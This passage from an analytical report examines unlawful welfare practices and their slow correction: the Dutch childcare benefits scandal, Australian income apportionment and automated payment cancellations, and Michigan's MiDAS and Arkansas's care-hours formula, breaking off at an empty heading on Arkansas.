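Wiebes testified that he had not heard of the investigation until that day. Less than a month later, he told MPs there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. In 2020 he called this answer idiotic. His officials had not told him about Palmen's memo, but he had the Ombudsman's report, which alone showed that the answer was wrong.

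Menno Snel succeeded Wiebes that October. His officials admitted mistakes in CAF 11 but told him that the investigation had started on good grounds, and that in 2016 the office had changed how it stopped payments. Snel agreed to apologise to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit, and he considered the matter closed. Those parents would have to claim damages individually.

### How the isolated cases added up

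After each warning, officials discussed what to do about a particular group of parents, but the rule that had put those parents in debt remained. This was partly excusable in 2013, when De Appelbloesem looked like one dishonest agency with unlucky customers. By August 2017, parents using at least three providers had been in similar trouble, two junior ministers had separately favoured collecting only the missing contribution, and officials knew of 20,000 families with unmanageable debts. It was no longer reasonable to treat CAF 11 as an exception, but van der Heijden and Kuipers report that tax authority policymakers still did, and the large-scale repayments continued.

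The Tweede Kamer committee found that earlier warnings were lost when one minister handed over to the next, and that ministers seldom asked whether a problem extended beyond the case they were handling. Tamara van Ark, who took over childcare policy from Asscher in October 2017, saw large repayments as a normal result of paying benefits in advance. In March 2018 officials told her about a plan to explore proportional awards, but she realised only later that the all-or-nothing rule was the reason for the plan.

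Ministers had also heard about the first two groups of parents as part of fraud cases. Asscher testified that this had made him more cautious about siding with the Appelbloesem parents, although he thought the agency's owner, not the parents, had committed the fraud. In the CAF 11 case, investigators had found no fraud at the agency, but officials kept treating its customers as suspects until June 2019.

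Partial repairs made it easier to regard a problem as solved. By mid-2016 the office had largely ended its practice of stopping payments to whole groups, so Snel could truthfully be told that part of the CAF 11 procedure had changed, although the repayment rule remained the same. The Ombudsman had also pointed out that the law required the office to give parents a second chance to send in missing documents. At first the office did this only in fraud investigations and other intensive checks. It extended the second chance to more cases in 2020, after media reports and further questions from the Ombudsman.

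### Why the highest administrative court upheld the rule

The Council of State thought that the law required the benefits office to demand full repayment, so the court did not ask whether the result was proportionate. It accepted full repayment even when the parent's only fault was in the paperwork.

These rulings became the tax authority's main reason for not changing its practice. Once the court had accepted the strict reading, officials could tell Weekers that a milder approach was illegal. The office then cited the case law as if it had not chosen this reading itself.

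Experts who advised the Tweede Kamer committee disagreed about how lenient the office could have been. Bert Marseille, a law professor, was convinced that the court would have accepted proportional repayments if the office had chosen them at the outset. Zijlstra, who wrote a paper on the case law for the committee, thought that the office had almost no legal room to be more lenient after the first rulings. He thought it possible but unlikely that the court would have changed its position sooner if the office had argued for a milder reading of the law, which it never did. The government could also have asked parliament to amend the law.

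On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position in two judgments. It ruled that the law let the office decide how much to reclaim, and that the office had to avoid consequences out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. Parliament had not changed the repayment rules in the meantime, so the court could have interpreted the law this way earlier.

On 9 October, shortly before the court's judgments, Snel and van Ark had decided to develop a system that would base the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid. The system took effect on 25 December 2019. The judgments did not prompt the ministers' decision, but they removed the legal argument against the change.

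Bouwmeester reports that in January 2021 the court's president acknowledged that the judiciary had gone along with the failures of the legislature and the government for too long. He said that judges had concentrated too much on keeping the case law consistent and had failed to do justice to people's circumstances. In a review cited by Bouwmeester, the Council of State also acknowledged that it had not given parents the protection they could expect from a court of last resort, and had long failed to recognise systematic problems at the tax authority.

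The president added that the lower courts had offered little resistance, but accepted that the Council should have done more with initiatives such as one by the Rotterdam court in 2013. Pointing to the lower courts is a weak defence because Bouwmeester found that the Council consistently overturned those that interpreted the law less strictly, which would have discouraged other judges from doing so.

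The committee behind the 2024 inquiry judged the courts more severely. According to the House of Representatives summary, it concluded that administrative judges had known about the policy's devastating results and ignored them. The two accounts are partly compatible. A judge could not see from a single file how the tax authority had selected and treated hundreds of other parents, but could see that one parent faced ruin, which was enough to raise the question of proportionality.

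Other explanations concern the court's attitude to parliament and the government. Bouwmeester cites the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, which thought Dutch judges' traditional deference to parliament had contributed. Some Dutch critics argue that the Council of State was too close to the government. Neither explanation accounts for the court's March 2017 ruling against the tax authority. That case was about how the authority had stopped the payments, so the judges could condemn its conduct without giving up their interpretation of the repayment rule.

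### Parliament before and after the laws took effect

Dutch MPs neglected both kinds of parliamentary control that Bouwmeester distinguishes. Before a law takes effect, MPs can amend or reject it. Afterwards, they can use questions, debates and inquiries to check how the government applies it.

When MPs debated the benefits act, they gave little thought to what large repayments would do to families. The government had told them that recipients would have to be aware of the financial risks of a wrong estimate. MPs may also have expected too much of future computer systems, which were supposed to manage the advance payments and corrections.

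They had another opportunity in 2013, when the government introduced an anti-fraud bill in response to the Bulgarian case. The Council of State, in its separate role as legislative adviser, warned that the bill would weaken benefit recipients' legal certainty and access to justice, and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Despite Weekers's warning about the effect on honest people, most MPs called for even stricter measures. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the Bulgarian fraud.

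MPs later supervised the government unevenly. They adopted De Mos's motion in 2010 but dropped the matter once the ministers replied. They rejected Siderius's 2014 motion for an independent investigation into the problems of parents with large repayments. They also voted down a later motion by Siderius and her colleague Paul Ulenbelt asking the government to collect only the missing contribution from the victims of De Parel. Wiebes had written in his own notes that nearly the same approach was reasonable.

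When MPs asked in May 2018 about the label "intent or gross negligence", which denied parents an affordable repayment plan, the government gave only a general answer. According to Bouwmeester, ministers also gave MPs incomplete information for a long time about the use of second nationality in fraud checks.

Ministers often refused to release documents, saying they contained officials' personal opinions on policy. The law allowed this exception, but the Tweede Kamer committee found that the government regularly applied it too broadly. When MPs first asked for Palmen's memo, the government left out the most important passages. MPs received the full text only after committee members read out the legal advice at a public hearing in late 2020.

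Ministers complained that they could not get information out of the tax authority, and Weekers and Wiebes compared the blockage to a layer of clay. This explains some of the wrong answers, since ministers could not pass on memos they had never seen. But the committee also found that the government had sometimes withheld or delayed information to get the legal or political result it wanted, so poor record-keeping does not explain all the failures.

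### Lawyers, journalists and a few MPs

González Pérez and her clients kept pursuing the CAF 11 case after Snel had considered it closed. In parliament, the most persistent questioners were Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in the governing coalition, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party. Bouwmeester notes that for years only a few individual MPs took significant action.

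In March 2019 Snel began to doubt that CAF 11 was an isolated case. He promised MPs an audit of similar investigations, but the auditors did not start until September. In May 2019 the cabinet appointed an outside committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, to advise on the treatment of the parents.

Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then led the benefits office to re-examine the grounds for CAF 11. By 4 June it was clear that the evidence had been too weak. The office could have discovered this much earlier, because the order to stop the payments in April 2014 had given little or no reason for doing so. Snel and Jaap Uijlenbroek, who now headed the tax authority, realised that the office had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. They also learned that a parent could lose several years of benefit over one missing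 document.

Snel now wanted to compensate the CAF 11 parents, but he decided to wait for Donner's advice. The government worried about legal risks and about having to pay many others. It also hoped that an outside committee's advice would persuade parents and MPs. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, the cost of paying the CAF 11 parents was not the obstacle. Meanwhile, Snel learned that the tax authority was still using forced collection against parents in other group investigations, and he agreed not to pause it.

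In late August the Socialist Party presented a dossier of parents' complaints, and further media reports followed. In October the House's finance committee demanded more information about the label of intent or gross negligence. Snel's officials finally told him in detail how staff had used the label. In early November, under pressure from MPs, he paused forced collection and stopped new uses of the label for repayment plans. The Tweede Kamer committee concluded that officials had spoken about the label only when people outside the ministry asked explicit questions.

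Donner's committee reported on 14 November that it had found institutional bias in CAF 11. By 24 December the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it then counted in the case.

### The 2020 report and the cabinet's resignation

The House set up its own committee in July 2020, and its chair, Chris van Dam, presented the report on 17 December. The members came from eight parliamentary groups and included Leijten, according to van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*. She had pressed ministers on the subject for years, so she was well informed but hardly neutral when she questioned witnesses under oath, including Palmen.

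The committee concluded that the government, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Weekers, Wiebes, Asscher and Prime Minister Mark Rutte had helped start the tough approach to fraud, but the committee did not find that they had known about all the methods used against parents. It listed points at which ministers and senior officials could have chosen differently, including the strict reading adopted in 2009, the inaction on excessive repayments between 2012 and 2016, and the decision not to follow Palmen's advice.

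The House had not asked the committee to investigate lower-ranking officials or the House itself. The 2024 inquiry did examine parliament. It found that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and neglected their duty to supervise the government, according to the House of Representatives summary. It also found that MPs and journalists had helped drive the demand for harsh anti-fraud measures. Journalists also helped expose the scandal.

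The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. That same day, Rutte sent parliament the government's response to the committee and a decision to widen compensation and pay affected parents a fixed sum (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). The all-or-nothing rule had ended more than a year earlier. The cabinet resigned to accept responsibility for the scandal, and its resignation did not stop any practice that was still harming parents.

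### Harm to families

Uijlenbroek, who headed the tax authority from 2017 to early 2020, acknowledged in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020) that the repayments had plunged families into poverty and strained relationships. He wrote that parents and children had gone without any luxury for years.

The label of intent or gross negligence could prolong this hardship indefinitely. Parents on a personal repayment plan normally paid what they could afford for two years. The tax authority then stopped actively collecting the rest, although it could deduct money from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. Parents with the label had no such time limit, and debt counselling services could turn them away.

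In February 2018 officials told Snel that families with the label might have to live at the level of social assistance for many years. The Ombudsman had also raised the problem that the tax authority was deducting old debts from current childcare benefit, so that some parents could no longer afford childcare. In response, the office told parents they could ask it to stop these deductions, but it took no further action on the label.

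The government later estimated that the tax authority had applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. It checked a sample and judged the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. The tax authority could therefore seldom justify a decision that had denied people affordable repayment. The 94% includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, so it does not show that everyone in those cases had been honest.

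A memo from February 2016 suggests one reason. To deal quickly with 7,000 requests for repayment plans, an official proposed giving the label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. When the Tweede Kamer committee finished its report, it still did not know whether the office had carried out the proposal.

Some affected parents also had children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands initially counted 1,115 such children from 2015 to 2020. That count did not establish that the benefit debts had caused the placements. Debt and eviction can put a family under severe strain, but the repayment rule affected low-income parents most, and their families are more likely to come into contact with child protection services for other reasons.

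In 2022 the statistics office compared affected families with similar families and found no indication that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. Such a comparison can miss effects in a small number of families, and it cannot show whether a particular child would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued the parents. That would require examining the family's file, and even then it might be impossible to separate the debt from the other problems that led to the placement.

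## Income apportionment and automated payment cancellations in Australia

After Robodebt ended, two more practices in the Australian welfare system turned out to be unlawful. The first, income apportionment, was a way of handling payslips that did not match benefit fortnights. The second, the Targeted Compliance Framework, is a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services in February 2020, was involved in both.

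### How apportionment worked

Until December 2020, the law generally required Centrelink to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person did the work. Many payslips did not show which days the person had worked. If a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, Centrelink often divided the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered and counted part of it in each fortnight. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, explained in *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023) that the agency could lawfully spread pay within one benefit fortnight, but not over more than one unless the person's hours and pay were regular.

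Suppose a casual worker gets a payslip every two weeks, and each pay period starts one week into a benefit fortnight. The first payslip shows A$1,400, of which the worker earned A$1,120 in the first week and A$280 in the second. The next shows A$400, all earned in its first week. The worker also had a full-time job earlier in the year, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the year.

| Benefit fortnight | Pay really earned | After apportionment | After averaging |
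|---|---|---|---|
| First | A$1,120 | A$700 | A$1,000 |
| Second | A$680 | A$900 | A$1,000 |
| Third | A$0 | A$200 | A$1,000 |
| Total | A$1,800 | A$1,800 | A$3,000 |

Apportionment moves real wages between neighbouring fortnights, while averaging adds wages from a job the worker no longer has. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of wages above A$100 a fortnight, as in the earlier Robodebt example, the correct reduction over the three fortnights is A$800. Apportionment gives A$750, and averaging gives A$1,350.

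In this case apportionment slightly favours the worker, because it uses the A$100 exemption in the third fortnight. But someone who earns enough in one fortnight to lose the whole benefit may also lose some of the next fortnight's benefit if part of the pay counts there.

Anderson was satisfied that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law. He contrasted this with Robodebt, which officials had started and continued without the legislative changes they knew it needed.

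### A short warning and a long repair

Anderson traced apportionment back to at least 2003. Ministers later dated it to the early 1990s, in the Australian Government's *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. The practice ended on 7 December 2020, when an unrelated change in the law required wages to be counted in the fortnight the employer pays them.

Senator Rex Patrick had questioned Services Australia about the lawfulness of the practice on 29 October 2020, less than six weeks earlier. Anderson mentions no earlier warning. So although the error lasted almost 30 years, it hardly counts as persistence in the sense used here, and the agencies cannot take credit for ending it quickly.

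Services Australia and the Department of Social Services were much slower to deal with the old debts. In February 2021 the tribunal ordered Services Australia to recalculate two of them. In July 2021 the agency paused its work on debts from before the change, according to the department's *Statement on historic income apportionment* (2023). It then left many people waiting while the two agencies sought legal advice.

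By August 2023 the backlog included 14,879 requests for a review, 6,654 for an explanation and about 87,000 potential debts, as Anderson reported in *Accountability in Action* (2023). Reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, against a target of 49. Staff told one complainant that recovery was on hold, but the agency then took the person's tax refund. In November 2023 prosecutors told Services Australia that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving custodial sentences.

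Anderson accepted that the agency should not recalculate debts before it knew the lawful method. But he thought it could have planned to check a sample much earlier, to find out how many people the mistake had affected and by how much. He also suggested that waiving debts on a large scale might be fairer than recalculating each one.

After improving their sampling, the agencies raised their estimate to about 5.5 million potentially affected debts, belonging to 3 million people. Anderson gave these figures to a Senate committee in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025* (2025). People had already repaid about 97% of the debts, and the sampling suggested that 37% would not change if recalculated. The median debt was A$330, and the average age was 19 years. Apportionment therefore probably affected many more people than Robodebt, but usually for much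 smaller sums.

### The Chaplin case and the 2025 Act

If Centrelink could not apportion wages, it needed another way to handle payslips that did not show the days worked. The test case was about Matthew Chaplin, who worked irregular shifts at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014–15. He mistakenly reported his take-home pay instead of his gross pay, so he was overpaid benefits.

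Chaplin's weekly payslips ran from Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnights began on Thursdays. For one payment of A$473.55, nobody could tell whether he had worked the hours before or after a new fortnight began on 7 August 2014. Chaplin argued that the department could not count such pay at all, while the department wanted to count it in the fortnight he received it.

The Full Court of the Federal Court dismissed his appeal by two to one in July 2025. Justice Kennett, who dissented, thought that pay counted only in the fortnight the person earned it. On that view, officials who did not know the fortnight could not include the pay when calculating a debt.

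The High Court of Australia unanimously accepted the department's method in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* on 17 June 2026. The judges did not believe parliament had wanted officials to ignore wages they knew a person had received just because they could not tell when the person had earned them. Chaplin's debt remained A$806.16.

This reasoning does not justify Robodebt, because Chaplin's payslips recorded particular payments, while the annual tax office figures used for Robodebt did not. Ministers acknowledged after the 2025 ruling that the Full Court had confirmed apportionment was unlawful.

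Parliament had changed the rules six months before the High Court's decision. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* retrospectively validated apportionment for wages earned from July 1991 to December 2020, but expressly excluded Robodebt's averaging. For new decisions about old wages, officials must assign the money to the fortnight in which the person earned it, if they can identify that fortnight. If they cannot, they must apportion the pay over the payslip period. If they do not know that period either, they use the date of receipt. Officials must now apportion pay in many of the cases where doing so used to be unlawful.

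The Act also set up a compensation scheme. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, and the agency had begun sending decisions by September 2026. The scheme pays up to A$600 for each eligible debt, and A$200 for a debt of the median size. People who accept a payment give up any legal claim over the use of apportionment in that debt.

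The scheme excludes debts for which the person was convicted of fraud. Services Australia reasons that a wrong amount does not change the intent to commit fraud, and that people can appeal. Anderson had warned that some people might have been convicted over amounts they did not receive, and that the bill did not directly address their cases.

### How the Targeted Compliance Framework works

The Targeted Compliance Framework began on 1 July 2018. It was meant to reserve financial penalties for people who repeatedly ignored their obligations, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and Services Australia decides on penalties. Private companies, known as employment services providers, set most jobseekers' obligations.

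The steps appear in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025):

1. A jobseeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason may receive a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the jobseeker to check whether the obligations are suitable.
3. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of meeting the obligations, the person enters the "penalty zone".
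4. In the penalty zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'.
5. A third failure leads to cancellation. The person must apply again and goes without payment for four weeks.

Suspensions are much more common than cancellations. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Deloitte showing that 194,670 of the 641,135 people with these obligations had a payment suspended in one quarter. People get the money back once they comply. But the payments are below the poverty line, so even a short suspension can leave someone unable to buy food or pay rent.

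### The law changed but the software did not

Before 8 April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if a jobseeker in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. An amendment on that date replaced "must" with "may", and officials then also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, they might decide against it if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

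Neither agency changed the software, which cancelled a jobseeker's payment as soon as an officer recorded that the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. Reprogramming it would have solved only part of the problem, because the officers did not consider whether to cancel the payment and needed to know that they had a choice.

Services Australia had nearly spotted this a year earlier. In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, its staff asked the employment department what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met a few days later, and the department then repeated that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

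Policy staff in the employment department thought its lawyers knew the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said the amendments had never been designed to support automated decisions. Each team assumed the other had checked, and the quality checks at both agencies missed the problem.

From April 2022 to July 2024, the system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service over most of that period.

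### From the warning to the pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the employment department on another matter told it that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, without a public announcement. The lawyers finalised their advice in September 2024.

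The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought the draft advice of March 2024 gave it enough certainty to act at once. He wrote that by continuing, the department appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers. The criticism is fair because the department could easily have reversed a pause, whereas a jobseeker who lost four weeks' income might have been unable to pay the rent.

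One older defect had been keeping some people in the penalty zone too long since 2018. The department's IT staff found it in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until August and September 2023. This defect and a similar one affected an estimated 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a third defect that led to 99 wrongful penalties.

In September 2024 staff found a problem with another kind of cancellation, and the department paused these cancellations that month. People who lost contact with their provider had 28 days to reconnect, but the system started counting the 28 days too early. Carney cites an estimate that the mistake had put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments, compared with 964 in the first group.

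In March 2025 the department also paused payment cancellations for refusing or losing a job and payment reductions for repeated failures. Deloitte then reviewed the IT system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. In its reply to the Ombudsman's first report, published in August 2025, Services Australia said the pauses would continue until both agencies were confident that decisions followed the law. Payment suspensions continued, and in December 2025 the Ombudsman recommended giving people in the penalty zone five days to respond before an automatic suspension.

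By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80 for the unlawful cancellations, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove losses the government had caused.

The 2022 amendments had also required the head of the employment department to issue rules protecting people who used digital services. More than three years later, no such rules existed. The department said it had delayed them after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that they would match government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued them and revised them later.

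### Were the problems reported faster than under Robodebt?

| | Robodebt | Income apportionment | Unlawful cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented doubt | 7 November 2014 | 29 October 2020 | September 2023 |
| Practice stopped | November 2019 | 7 December 2020 | 4 July 2024 |
| Ombudsman learned of the legal doubt | 1 March 2017 | 17 February 2023 | 27 November 2024 |
| Time from first doubt to Ombudsman | About 28 months | About 28 months | About 14 months |

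The employment department told the Ombudsman about the cancellations in half the time it had taken under Robodebt, but disclosure of the apportionment problem did not improve. From March 2021 the Ombudsman's office was handling complaints about delayed debt reviews, but Services Australia did not mention the legal problem behind them. Anderson said this fell short of what he expected of a government agency.

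The agencies were also more forthcoming than they had been over Robodebt. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff had to ask for the missing advice on Robodebt, and Social Services sent it with a false explanation. In the two later cases, officials approached the Ombudsman themselves and admitted there was a problem. The Royal Commission may have made them more willing to do so, as it was still under way when Services Australia offered its briefing on apportionment in January 2023.

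Ministers described apportionment as a genuine misinterpretation of the law that had spared benefit recipients paperwork. They agreed that the agencies had taken too long to resolve it (the Australian Government's *Statement on historic income apportionment*). The employment department accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report and acknowledged that it had not properly translated the law into decisions and software in either 2018 or 2022. It also acknowledged that responsibility for checking the system was split between its legal, policy and operations staff.

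These explanations fit the evidence on how both mistakes began, but they are less convincing for the ten months after September 2023, when the employment department knew the cancellations might be unlawful and had the power to pause them.

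## Systems ended by courts and campaigns: Michigan, Arkansas and SyRI

Australia's employment department paused its unlawful cancellations after advice from lawyers it had hired. In Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands, outsiders sued. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, Arkansas used a formula to set disabled people's hours of home care, and the Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search linked records for possible fraudsters.

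### How Michigan automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in financial trouble when it ordered the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state auditor had also found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. Contractors built MiDAS, and the agency was using it to decide fraud cases by October 2013.

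The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion in a lawsuit against two of the contractors, calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and a claimant's eligibility for benefit.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
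3. If no reply arrived in time, the software recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same result, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose.
4. The agency demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment had reached US$500.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

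Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. A failure to respond counted as evidence of what a person had earned under Robodebt, and in Michigan it also counted as proof of dishonesty.

Some of this approach came from CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency on fraud. CSG recommended spreading a claimant's earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures, essentially the income averaging that Australia later automated. It wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. It also suggested removing questions that let claimants explain an overpayment as a mistake.

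But CSG proposed having an examiner review each case rather than leaving the decision to software. It also proposed that the questionnaire state the sums at stake and that a reply was required. The agency's new questionnaire had no such warning and gave no facts about the allegation.

Claimants could easily miss the deadline, as Patti Jo Cahoo did. She stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She admitted that she had stopped reading the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming benefits. In May 2015, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and ordered her to repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved house, but the agency kept writing to her old address. It collected almost US$6,000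 from her wages and tax refunds.

### What Michigan found when it checked

The agency began reviewing its fraud findings in 2015. By September, staff had checked 7,328 cases and upheld 582, about 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015). In a larger batch, 20,965 of 22,427 findings did not involve fraud, as the trade union body Michigan Building Trades reported. That batch produced the error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93%.

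The completed review gave a lower figure. In August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

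The percentages imply about 34,000 wrongful findings by computer alone and 10,000 more in cases an investigator had handled. That probably explains why Bouwmeester gives a total of 34,000 false accusations, while WKAR (2017) reports 44,000 reversals.

Cases involving an investigator were wrong less often, but their 44% error rate was still very high. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff who decided cases themselves applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant had not answered. An employee who followed the rules would therefore have made the same mistake as the software. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not show exactly how much the investigators helped.

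These error rates are for accusations of fraud, and many of the people accused had still been overpaid. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. With the penalty, the state could demand five times the overpayment from such a person. Other cases involved an error much like the one in Robodebt's averaging. An employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

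### Why the automatic findings stopped

The agency had signs of trouble before anyone sued. According to records described by Government Technology, its officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. They would neither confirm nor deny a fault in moving records from a 30-year-old mainframe. The backlog of appeals also grew, peaking at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. FOX 17 (2016), reporting on a state audit, quoted a complaint that people took time off work to attend fraud hearings, only to see their cases dismissed.

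That April the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued over what it called "robo-adjudication", together with several claimants and the United Auto Workers union (Michigan Public, 2015). They argued that the agency was violating people's right to due process by penalizing them before they had spoken to anyone. The notices also gave no source for the discrepancy.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 without a court order, about 22 months after the earliest cases in its review and four months after the lawsuit was filed. Carr attributes the change to public criticism, and the federal Department of Labor also reviewed the automated decisions. Given the timing, the lawsuit probably contributed, but nothing in the record separates its effect from those other pressures.

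The case led to much of the repair. A federal judge found flaws in the system in 2016, and the state later agreed to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the findings. When State of Michigan (2017) announced the agreement, staff were reviewing about 50,000 cases. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, and the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, with a person checking each fraud finding.

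### Nine years to compensation

Refunds returned the money the state had taken, but they did not compensate people for a lost home or a ruined credit record. The class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* sought damages for such losses.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded US$19,910 from him. He protested in time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its findings "null and void" on 30 September 2015 and later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

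His case continued because he was seeking damages for the way the state had taken his property, and a refund did not settle that claim. In Australia, Human Services had avoided a ruling in Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt case by reducing her debt to zero.

The state then fought the lawsuit on two legal points for almost seven years. It argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, and the Court of Appeals agreed in 2017. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit for suing ran from the day the state first took a person's property, so Bauserman and one other named plaintiff could continue, but a third had sued too late. The state also argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution when state law offered other remedies. The Supreme Court rejected this four to three in July 2022, because an appeal against a benefit decision could not remedy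 the taking of property without a fair procedure.

The parties announced a US$20 million settlement three months later. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. The automatic findings had stopped more than eight years earlier.

Only about 3,000 people qualified, compared with the 49,910 whose cases the state had reviewed. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the class included only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number who qualified. The time limit therefore excluded many of the earliest victims, who had to sue within six months, often before they could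 have known that thousands of others were in the same position.

### Arkansas: care hours that nobody could explain

In Arkansas the government was cutting home care for disabled people. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for attendants to help them with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), in a merged programme that served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

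The formula grouped people by their diagnosis and their answers to a questionnaire, and each person's group determined their hours of care. Most people could receive fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the newspaper report *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). States wanted to contain the cost of home care as needs increased, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI. The federal Medicaid agency had also approved the merged programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool.

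Disabled people who later sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said that people were developing bedsores and skipping meals because nobody was there to help them. After the cuts, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands, sometimes had nobody to help her use the toilet, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

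*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who asked why their care hours had fallen and found that nobody in the state government could explain it. The person had the same illness as before, and a nurse still knew what help they needed, but a formula now set the hours. An outside organisation, interRAI, had designed the formula and another vendor had put it into software, so officials depended on calculations that they could not readily trace from a person's answers to the result.

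The software also contained errors. The Markup (2020) reported that, during litigation, advocates discovered the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. A patient could see that 20 hours of care were missing but could not have found this mistake from the assessment alone. Getting the evidence took a lawsuit, which fits the finding in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) that litigants usually win when they obtain evidence about an algorithm and usually lose when they don't.

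### A procedural victory and a slow ending

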